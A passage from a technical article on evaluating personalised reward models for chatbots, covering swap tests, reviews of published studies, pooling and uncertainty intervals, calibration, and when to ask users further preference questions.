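These figures apply when the personal model changes the prediction for about a quarter of pairs, as in the running example. The personal directions in Eldagla and colleagues' model were nearly the same as the population's, so they probably changed far fewer predictions. The near-zero difference on Community Alignment is therefore good evidence that this model's deviations from the population direction were useless, but weaker evidence that no method could gain two points on the same people.

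The swap test needs fewer users because a stranger's weights reduce accuracy more than the population's do. In the running example, with 15 held-out pairs per user, about 75 users are enough to detect the 8-point gap between a user's own estimate and a stranger's, compared with about 340 to detect the 2.7-point gain over the population. A swap gap near zero among PRISM's 1,029 participants is therefore more informative than a near-zero gain over the population. The swap test can still miss personal deviations that point in the right direction, because accuracy changes only when a prediction switches from one response to the other, and heavy pooling can make the deviations too small to cause switches. Scoring the predicted probabilities, for example with log loss, would detect these smaller changes.

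### When the candidates already suit the user

Swapping weights may also have no effect because the choice is already settled without them. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a language model wrote 64 candidate explanations of why a product or business would suit a particular user. Reward models then chose one, and the researchers scored the choice by its overlap with text the user had written. The trained personal methods included LoRe, PReF and PAL, which learned about each user from labelled pairs drawn from up to eight of that user's past interactions.

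Replacing each user's fitted weights or examples with another user's changed the score by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained personal methods' scores differed by up to 0.022 on the same data, so the choice of method affected the score far more than whose weights or examples it used.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to the prompt used to generate the candidates, which included a summary of the user. All 64 candidates were therefore already tailored to the user, and the reward model was needed only to pick the one closest to what the user would write. The same would happen in the running example if a chatbot offered only detailed answers to a user who likes detail. The user's weight on detail would be correct but useless for choosing among them.

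The weights may also have contained no information about the user. Repeating the swap on candidates written without the summary would help test this. If the user's own weights then did better than a stranger's, the prompt had already fitted the earlier candidates to the preferences those weights capture. Swapping the summaries instead of the weights would show how much the prompt contributes.

### What people prefer in live comparisons

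The human studies of FSPO and PReF are more encouraging. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people to test FSPO, which is given a user's earlier choices in its prompt. Participants first chose between pairs of responses, then compared FSPO's answers to new questions with those of a model given no information about them. They preferred FSPO's answers in 68% of comparisons with the language model it started from and 72% with a version fine-tuned on varied answers from the same training data.

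The 68% win rate is unlikely to be due to chance. Singh and colleagues' significance test treats every answer as independent, although each of the 50 participants answered several questions. But even with only one independent answer per participant, the standard error would be 6.6 points, and 68% would still be more than two standard errors above 50%.

FSPO's training may have improved its answers for nearly everybody, so its wins don't show that it learned about the individual. In Singh and colleagues' tests with simulated users, a model trained on preferences with the same loss function, apparently without any information about the user, beat the starting model 72% of the time. FSPO with that loss beat the starting model 83% of the time. About two thirds of FSPO's margin over 50% could therefore come from answers that are better for users in general. The human study had no such comparison,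 so this share is unknown for real people.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a 67% win rate for PReF, but this result has a similar weakness. The personalised answers were revisions of the ordinary ones, so they may have been better for any reader. The study does at least show that a system whose shared reward functions came from simulated users can produce answers that real people prefer.

Both studies could have included a swap by showing participants some answers tailored to another participant. For PReF, this would also have solved the second-draft problem, because both answers would be revisions. Shenfeld and colleagues' confidence interval implies a standard error of about 4.9 points. A study of the same size, with equally varied participants, would have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over swapped answers if the true win rate were at least 64%.

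### Larger gains where users disagree strongly

Personal models can learn individual tastes when people disagree strongly and supply enough data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which at least 30% of users dissent | How often the majority's choice matches a user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated) | 6 | 98% | 51–59% |
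| Personal-LLM (simulated) | 8 | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR (human) | 5 | 27% | 81–87% |

Where users disagreed strongly, the methods' accuracies differed by up to 36%. On TL;DR, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts, all but one of the methods performed about equally, whether or not they were personalized. The majority's choice matched each annotator's at least 81% of the time, and some of the remaining mismatches must come from annotators' inconsistency, which no model can predict.

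One of the simulated users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model failed for this user, but a separate model trained only on that user's choices succeeded. Because its training data included nobody else's choices, the separate model must have learned the individual's preferences rather than a better average.

Results on Personal-LLM don't show that a few choices from a real person are enough to learn that person's reward function, because the dataset contains about 42,000 comparisons per user and its simulated users never contradict themselves. Dong and colleagues found that with 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, GPO, which learns from many users how to adapt to another, came close to the accuracy of separate models for each user. Thirty perfectly reliable answers can supply up to 30 bits of information. By the earlier calculation, supplying as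 much would take at least 108 answers from a person who answers correctly 80% of the time, and almost 700 from a person who answers correctly 62% of the time.

In this study, fitting models to individuals on the simulated datasets also lowered their accuracy on a separate benchmark of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. Accuracy hardly changed for models fitted on TL;DR. A developer should therefore test a fitted model's safety and reasoning as well as how accurately it predicts the user's choices.

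*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also found that the benefit depends on the data. They used a version of TL;DR that they describe as having simple binary style preferences, with about 100 comparisons from each new user for fitting and testing. LoRe predicted 83% of these users' held-out choices and PAL 87%, compared with 74% for a shared model. On PRISM, with about 15 comparisons from each new user, none of the seven personal methods beat the shared model. The shared model scored 64.5% on the full test set, and the best personal method scored 62.7%.

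The comparison is a less direct test than setting personal deviations to zero, because the shared and personal models also differed in design. PRISM had only 139 new users, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 3 points even with unlimited held-out pairs. The result therefore rules out a large advantage for these methods on PRISM, but not a gain of one or two points.

### A benchmark in which each user has different needs

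*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which the better answer depends on the user. Each of its 2,830 questions is from a different person and comes with a list of what that person needed from the answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer to meet those needs and another to neglect them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the needs, giving the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5.

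Without any information about the user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the topic. With the list of the user's needs, it was right at least 97.8% of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores without user information to an overlap between personal needs and what most people want, such as practical advice. The answers that neglected the user's needs were also slightly worse in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.7 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, while the others scored 4.9 to 5.0. A personal model that scores 70% on this benchmark may therefore have learned nothing about individuals. The baseline for its score should be its own accuracy without user information, rather than 50%.

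Ma and colleagues made that comparison for five methods on three topics, adding a description of the user based on past questions. The description raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and topic when the base was an 8-billion-parameter language model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter model. Each topic has roughly 1,000 questions, so by the earlier calculation a change of less than about 4 points could easily be chance, and most of the changes were smaller than that. The largest gain was 7.4 points, for PAL, which was no more accurate than random guessing without the description and still only 57% accurate with it.

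The benchmark is good evidence that general-purpose reward models miss much of what individuals need. It can't show whether a model learns from a few choices, because each person contributes only one question. One could still do a swap by giving the model a description of a different person.

### From predicting choices to writing for the user

A reward model that passes every test may still not improve what a chatbot writes. Rezk and colleagues examined this with Pref-LaMP, a dataset of researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave them. They first tested whether the reward models could distinguish a paper's real title from that of a similar paper. They then used the reward models to guide a language model, word by word, in writing a title for a new abstract, and measured how many words that title shared with the real one.

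A shared reward model picked the real title 85% of the time and LoRe 66%. When they helped a 7-billion-parameter language model write titles, the overlap with the real titles was nearly the same, at 45.96 and 45.97 out of 100, compared with 45.46 without any reward model. Across methods, higher accuracy at picking titles did not go with better writing.

The mismatch may come partly from how Rezk and colleagues built the choices. The wrong title belonged to another paper, so a model could often reject it by checking whether it fitted the abstract, without knowing anything about the researcher's style. The method of guiding the language model may also have been too weak for a learned preference to affect the text.

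The study also shows why a reward model shouldn't be used to score text it helped produce. GenARM, a shared reward model designed to guide writing, scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones at least 99.8% of the time. But at 7 billion parameters, the guided titles were slightly further from the real titles than the unguided ones were.

The best results came from putting examples of the researcher's own choices in the prompt. Randomly chosen examples raised the overlap score to 47.4, and examples from papers similar to the new one raised it to 48.9. The model may have learned the researcher's style from these examples, but it may also have picked up vocabulary from the field or the usual form of an academic title. Replacing the examples with another researcher's titles on the same subject would separate these explanations.

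## Reporting uncertainty and deciding when to act on it

A model can pass all these tests across a thousand users and still be wrong about the next one. Before acting on an estimate of one user's reward function, a developer needs to know how uncertain the estimate is and whether that uncertainty affects what the chatbot should do.

### One user's record from start to finish

Take again the user who picked the detailed answer in three of ten comparisons. These answers alone give a weight of −0.85, with a standard error of 1/√(10 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 0.69. Pooling this with the population prior gives the combined estimate:

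0.54 × (−0.85) + 0.46 × 0.5 = −0.23

The approximate posterior has a standard deviation of 0.51. The data raise the probability that the user prefers concise answers from 25% to about 67%. The earlier figure of −0.29 for the same record assumed a sampling variance of 0.40, the smallest that ten answers allow, but these ten answers imply 0.48. Both calculations treat the user's own estimate as normally distributed. The exact posterior has a mean of −0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.49, and gives a probability of 71%.

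The prior, which describes other people, supplies 46% of the combined estimate, and a developer should state this share. A user who picked the detailed answer in 43 of 100 comparisons also has a combined estimate of −0.23, but the prior supplies only 7% of it.

When the prior's share is large, the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. Schmid and Yang advise analysts with little data to try several priors. The table compares results under several priors for the user with three detailed picks in ten, using the exact method.

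| Prior | Prefers concise, before the data | Prefers concise, after | Estimated weight | Next choice is detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.4 | 11% | 35% | 0.13 | 53% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.75 | 25% | 71% | −0.27 | 44% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.5 | 37% | 86% | −0.67 | 35% |
| Two camps, at 0.875 and −1 | 20% | 89% | −0.79 | 32% |

*The normal priors have a mean of 0.5. The two-camp prior is the one described earlier, with 80% of users preferring detail.*

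The wider prior and the two-camp prior both strengthen the case for concise answers, but a developer who believed that users hardly differ would reach the opposite conclusion from the same ten choices. The conclusion therefore depends as much on the spread of the prior as on this user's choices, and the developer can learn that spread only from other users.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The standard deviation of 0.51 measures uncertainty about the weight, and it shrinks as the user answers more questions. This user has a 44% chance of picking the detailed answer next time, but only about 5% of the variance in that choice comes from not knowing the weight. The other 95% comes from the user's inconsistency and would remain even if the developer knew the weight exactly. In Schmid and Yang's medical parallel, a doctor may be almost certain that a treatment works in 80% of patients, but it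 will still fail in one patient in five.

The model may also be wrong. The user's taste may depend on a feature that the model lacks or change from task to task, and their choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Neither the 0.51 nor the 44% accounts for these possibilities, and a developer can only explore them by changing the assumptions, as the table does for the prior.

*RewardUQ* (2026) sets out a common framework for reward models that give upper and lower bounds on each response's reward, and evaluates them on calibration as well as accuracy. The bounds reflect uncertainty from limited training data, so a model with plenty of data but a missing feature could have narrow bounds that exclude the true reward.

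*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives confidence intervals for a learned reward when the people giving feedback differ. The intervals are wider than they would be if everyone were alike, because the method must also estimate those differences. But they measure uncertainty about a reward that all the raters share, so one user's reward may lie far outside even a correct interval.

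### Calibrated forecasts that contain nothing personal

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. In the running example, users pick the detailed answer 61% of the time overall, so a system that knows nothing about individuals can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting 61% for every user. Yet one user in fifty picks the detailed answer less than 27% of the time, and another one in fifty picks it more than 88% of the time.

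Maas, Kent and colleagues (2023), in *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect*, show the same problem in medicine. They fitted a model to a simulated trial of 3,600 patients. Its predictions of bad outcomes were reasonably well calibrated, but its predictions of how much the treatment would help each patient were not. To measure the error in predicted benefit, they paired each untreated patient with a similar treated one and compared the difference in their outcomes with the difference the model predicted. In a further simulation, the average calibration error was 0.002 for the true model and at least 0.043 for three deliberately distorted ones. Because each pair contains two different people, the method checks effects among similar patients rather than in one patient.

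A preference dataset allows a more direct check, because the same user makes many choices. The developer can group held-out pairs by how much the personal model's forecast differs from the population forecast. Where the personal model gives the detailed answer a 20 percentage point lower chance of being chosen, users should choose it 20 points less often than the population forecast predicts. This check can't test a personal model whose forecasts always match the population's, even if that model is well calibrated overall.

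### Coverage on average and coverage for each user

The combined estimate has a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 0.8. If the prior is correct, the coverage of such intervals (the share that contain the true weight) is 95% on average across users, but it varies from user to user. Pooling shifts the centres of unusual users' intervals away from their true weights.

| User's true weight | Coverage, user's answers only | Coverage, pooled |
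|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 99% |
| −0.50 | 95% | 92% |
| −1.00 | 95% | 81% |
| −1.50 | 95% | 62% |

*Ten answers per user, under the normal approximation. The intervals extend 1.24 either side of the estimate without pooling and 0.95 with it.*

The pooled interval is shorter because it does not guarantee 95% coverage for each user. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, explain that this loss is unavoidable, because an interval that covers every possible weight 95% of the time can be at most 15% shorter, on average, than the one based on the user's answers alone.

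Average coverage can also fall short if the analyst assumes a bell curve and the true distribution has another shape. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a nominal 95% interval may then cover as few as 74% of users. This worst case requires heavy pooling. As a rule of thumb, coverage stays above 90% if B, the share of the estimate that comes from the person's own data, is at least 0.3. In the running example, B reaches 0.3 after four answers. After ten answers, average coverage is at least about 94%.

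Their robust interval keeps the pooled estimate at its centre but uses a wider margin. Write s for the standard error of the user's own estimate. The two intervals are

normal prior: pooled estimate ± 1.96 × √B × s

robust: pooled estimate ± c × B × s

The number c comes from searching all distributions of weights with the observed variance for the one that would make the interval miss most often. In the running example, c is about 2.8 after ten answers, and the margin grows from 0.95 to 1.04, still well below the 1.24 without pooling. Also using the distribution's fourth moment, which measures how heavy its tails are, rules out some extreme cases and can shorten the interval.

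The theory assumes many users and nearly normal estimates, but estimates from ten binary choices fit the second assumption poorly. In simulations by Armstrong and colleagues with ten skewed measurements per unit, the robust intervals covered as few as 88% of the true values, and the ordinary intervals as few as 78%.

The robust interval also fails for users far from the mean, who are roughly the same users for whom pooling increases squared error. A developer who suspects that the intervals fail more often for one recorded group, such as older users, can include age in the prior. The method then controls average coverage within age groups, as long as the spread of weights is similar in each group or the developer estimates it separately for each group.

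### Intervals that assume almost nothing

Conformal inference works without the assumptions about how weights vary. The analyst fits any model to part of the data, records its errors on the rest, and makes the interval wide enough to contain 95% of those errors. If new cases come from the same population, the interval covers 95% of them on average, even if the model is bad, although a bad model makes the interval wider.

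Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, adapt this to medicine, where a treatment's effect on a patient depends on an outcome that nobody observes. They construct an interval for the missing outcome and subtract the observed one. When some kinds of patient are more likely to receive the treatment, they weight the recorded errors to compensate. The method guarantees average coverage in a randomised trial where everybody takes the assigned treatment.

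Simulated studies of 1,000 people also tested what happens when a reader treats an interval for a conditional average effect as an interval for an individual's effect. Two widely used methods for average effects produced short intervals that missed most of the variation between individuals, so their coverage of individual effects was far below 95%. The conformal intervals had close to 95% coverage throughout.

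Conformal inference is hard to apply to preferences because nobody observes a user's weight. A developer can use conformal inference to predict the user's next choice, but hardly any user in the running example is 95% predictable. For most users, a 95% prediction set would have to contain both answers, making it correct but useless. The developer could instead ask 199 users for several hundred answers each, treat the resulting weights as known, and measure the error in each user's estimate when it uses only ten answers. The 190th smallest error is the margin for a 95% interval. That interval would cover 95% of new users on average, if they resemble people willing to answer hundreds of questions.

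Conformal intervals don't guarantee coverage for each user either. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older ones. Earlier work had proved that, without assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual unless its intervals are infinitely wide on average. If a characteristic such as age can take any value, the data contain nobody exactly like the new patient, and without assumptions the outcome at that exact age could be anything.

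Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Intervals that miss only 0.5% of people overall would meet it, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. If errors follow a bell curve, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, and if errors have long tails, they could be much wider. The developer in the earlier example would also need at least 199 users with long records to get a finite margin at all. A guarantee for a limited list of groups, fixed in advance, is easier to meet.

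The interval from a user's own answers covers each user 95% of the time, as the table shows. The impossibility result does not apply here because the interval assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a stable weight.

### Variational Reward Factorization

Lee and colleagues built uncertainty into a low-rank reward model. Their method, Variational Reward Factorization, works in four steps for a new user:

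1. A neural network turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution over positions in a shared space of preferences.
2. The method multiplies these distributions together. The result is centred on their average position, with more weight on the narrower distributions, and it becomes narrower with every comparison.
3. Each shared reward function has a normal distribution in the same space. The closer it is to the user's, in both position and width, the larger its weight.
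4. If the shared functions disagree about a pair of responses, the method moves its forecast towards 50%.

The distribution in step 2 describes the user's position, and step 3 converts it into a single set of weights, so the method never produces an interval for a weight. The formula in step 2 also doesn't account for whether the comparisons agree, so two that point in opposite directions narrow the distribution as much as two that point the same way, unless the network has given each of them a wide distribution.

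The discount in step 4 measures something else again. Suppose a user has equal weights on two shared functions, and the difference in reward between two responses is 3 under one function and −1 under the other. The weighted average is 1, for which the Bradley-Terry formula gives 73%. The variance between the functions is 4, and the method forecasts

1 / (1 + exp(−1/√(1 + 4π/8))) = 65%

The discount would apply even if the developer had a thousand answers and knew for certain that the user's weights were equal. It would not apply to a user whose one comparison put all the weight on a single function. Lee and colleagues note that the two measures capture uncertainty at different levels.

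On 623 new PRISM users with about ten comparisons each, the method predicted 61.6% of held-out choices, compared with 60.8% for PAL and 60.2% for a shared model. By the earlier calculation, a single test of this size can reliably detect only gains of about 2.3 points or more. The advantage over the shared model was larger for simulated users with very diverse tastes (95.1% versus 90.5%).

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons from one to nine. Their method was the most accurate at every number, and its lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9%, with a single comparison. They attribute this to what the method has learned from other users. One comparison gives little information about a person, and in the running example it never changes the best guess about what the user prefers. The lead may therefore reflect a better model of people in general. A test with swapped users could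 have checked this.

The calibration results concern forecasts of choices. On PRISM, the average gap between forecast and actual frequencies was 8.4 percentage points for the shared model and 2.7 for the new method. On TL;DR, the new method reduced the gap from 13.5 to 7.6 points with 100 training comparisons per user, but with 150 the gap was 11.6 for the shared model and 12.2 for the new method. Moving forecasts towards 50% corrects overconfidence even when the adjustment has nothing to do with the individual. Lee and colleagues did not test whether users with wider distributions were harder to predict by the amount their widths implied, or how often the distributions contained a user's true position.

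### Intervals for one user's scores

Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, construct confidence intervals for an individual user's scores and for that user's ranking of the items. As in a low-rank reward model, they assume that a few shared features explain most of a table of users' scores for items. Each user compares some randomly chosen pairs of items. They fit the table with a penalty, take one more step of a standard optimisation method to remove the penalty's bias, and then use the table's low-rank structure to reduce the noise.

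Fan and colleagues' proof bounds the largest error anywhere in the table of users' scores. Earlier results for users with different tastes bounded only the total error, which could be small even if one user's scores were badly wrong. The guarantee requires users to compare pairs from a common list of items, and the number of pairs per user can differ by at most a constant factor. A common list suits videos, and the experiments used data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Chatbots fit these conditions less well, because they write new responses for each user, and on LM Arena a few users cast a large share of the votes.

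### Default, personalise or ask

A developer can now use the estimate to choose an answer. Suppose that when users get the answer they like less, they lose the difference in reward, which is the absolute value of their weight w. If the developer gives a detailed answer, the loss is zero when w is positive and −w when w is negative. Averaging each action's loss over the exact posterior gives its expected loss.

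| Detailed picks out of ten | Probability of preferring concise | Loss from the default (detailed) | Loss from personalising (concise) | Value of one more answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 52% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0 |

*Losses and values are in units of reward per response.*

For the user with three detailed picks, the loss per response is 0.09 for concise answers and 0.36 for detailed ones, so the developer should personalise. Further questioning could reduce the loss by at most 0.09 per response.

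Asking the user to compare one more pair of answers would have no value here. Even if they picked the detailed answer, the estimate would rise only from −0.27 to −0.14, and the chatbot should still give concise answers. A question has value only if some possible reply would change the chatbot's action. If the user had instead picked the detailed answer four times in ten, one more detailed pick would move the estimate from −0.03 to 0.09 and switch the chatbot to detailed answers. The chance of that pick is 49%, so the expected value of asking is 0.49 × 0.09, or about 0.04.

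For the user with three detailed picks in ten, the action would change only after three more detailed picks in a row. That has a 10% chance of happening and would then bring an average gain of 0.08 per response, so asking up to three more questions is worth 0.008 per response. The developer can stop as soon as the user picks a concise answer, so the expected number of questions is 1.6. If the effort of answering each question offsets 0.05 of the gain, asking is worthwhile only if the chatbot will write more than ten further responses of this kind. For the user with four detailed picks, a single question is worthwhile after two such responses.

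The calculation should therefore include the number of future responses. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study this for AI agents that do tasks such as booking travel for the same person. In their example, asking about a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking never asks, although the benefit over four bookings would outweigh the penalty. They value a question by its total expected benefit over future tasks, minus the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing personal information. In each session, the agent asks the most valuable questions that fit within a limit, puts off the others, and skips any that the user has refused to answer.

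In simulations where each user had 20 tasks, 34% of the preferences worth learning were worth it only because they could be reused across tasks. The new method learned 80% of these preferences, while a method that considered one task at a time learned 5%. Asking users about every preference gave worse results than not asking at all.

Wang and colleagues simulate users with fixed profiles that the agent can query, so one answer settles a preference. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which weighs the number of questions against how closely the output matches the user's wishes, makes a similar assumption. When choices are noisy, counting future uses isn't enough to value a question. One more answer from the user with three detailed picks is worth zero, even over a thousand responses, so the developer has to value several questions together. The same applies to a new user's first answer, because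 even a concise pick leaves the estimate at about 0.2.

Other systems stop asking questions when the answers become uninformative. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's values by a normal distribution over 32 numbers and updates it after each survey answer. It picks the question expected to reveal most about the person's other answers, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first one was. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the gain in accuracy from using all of a person's answers.

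Xu and colleagues also ran the swap test. A person's own profile predicted their survey answers 8.7 points better than another person's did, so the system had learned about individuals. But survey questions state a view directly and probably reveal more than a choice between two chatbot responses. A stopping rule based on information can also allow questioning to continue for too long. In the running example, every answer provides some information about the weight, even when it can't change what the chatbot does.

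Labelling a user calls for a different threshold from choosing an answer. To label someone a responder in the diet study, Schmid and Yang required more than a 50% chance of meaningful improvement and less than a 10% chance of getting worse. If a weight below −0.5 counts as a meaningful preference for concise answers, the user with three detailed picks has only a 32% chance of having one. A profile page should therefore not say that the user likes brevity, although concise answers are still the better choice for now. People also differ in how much certainty they want before acting, and Schmid and Yang recommend a formal decision model that makes the losses explicit.

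The expected losses are averages over everybody with the same record, so unusual users still face a higher risk of a wrong direction. The losses also depend on the prior. With the narrowest prior in the first table, the default would be better for this user. A cautious developer could choose to personalise only if the action stays the same under every plausible prior.

A report on one user should contain:

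- the choices the user made, when they made them, and how the responses in each pair differed
- the estimate from those choices alone, the pooled estimate, and the prior's share of it
- the probability that the user prefers each kind of answer, under at least two priors
- an interval for the weight, and whether its coverage holds for each user or only on average
- the forecast for the next choice, next to the forecast for a user with no record
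- the assumptions that the user's choices cannot test, such as which features matter
- the recommended action, its expected loss, and the further answers that would change it
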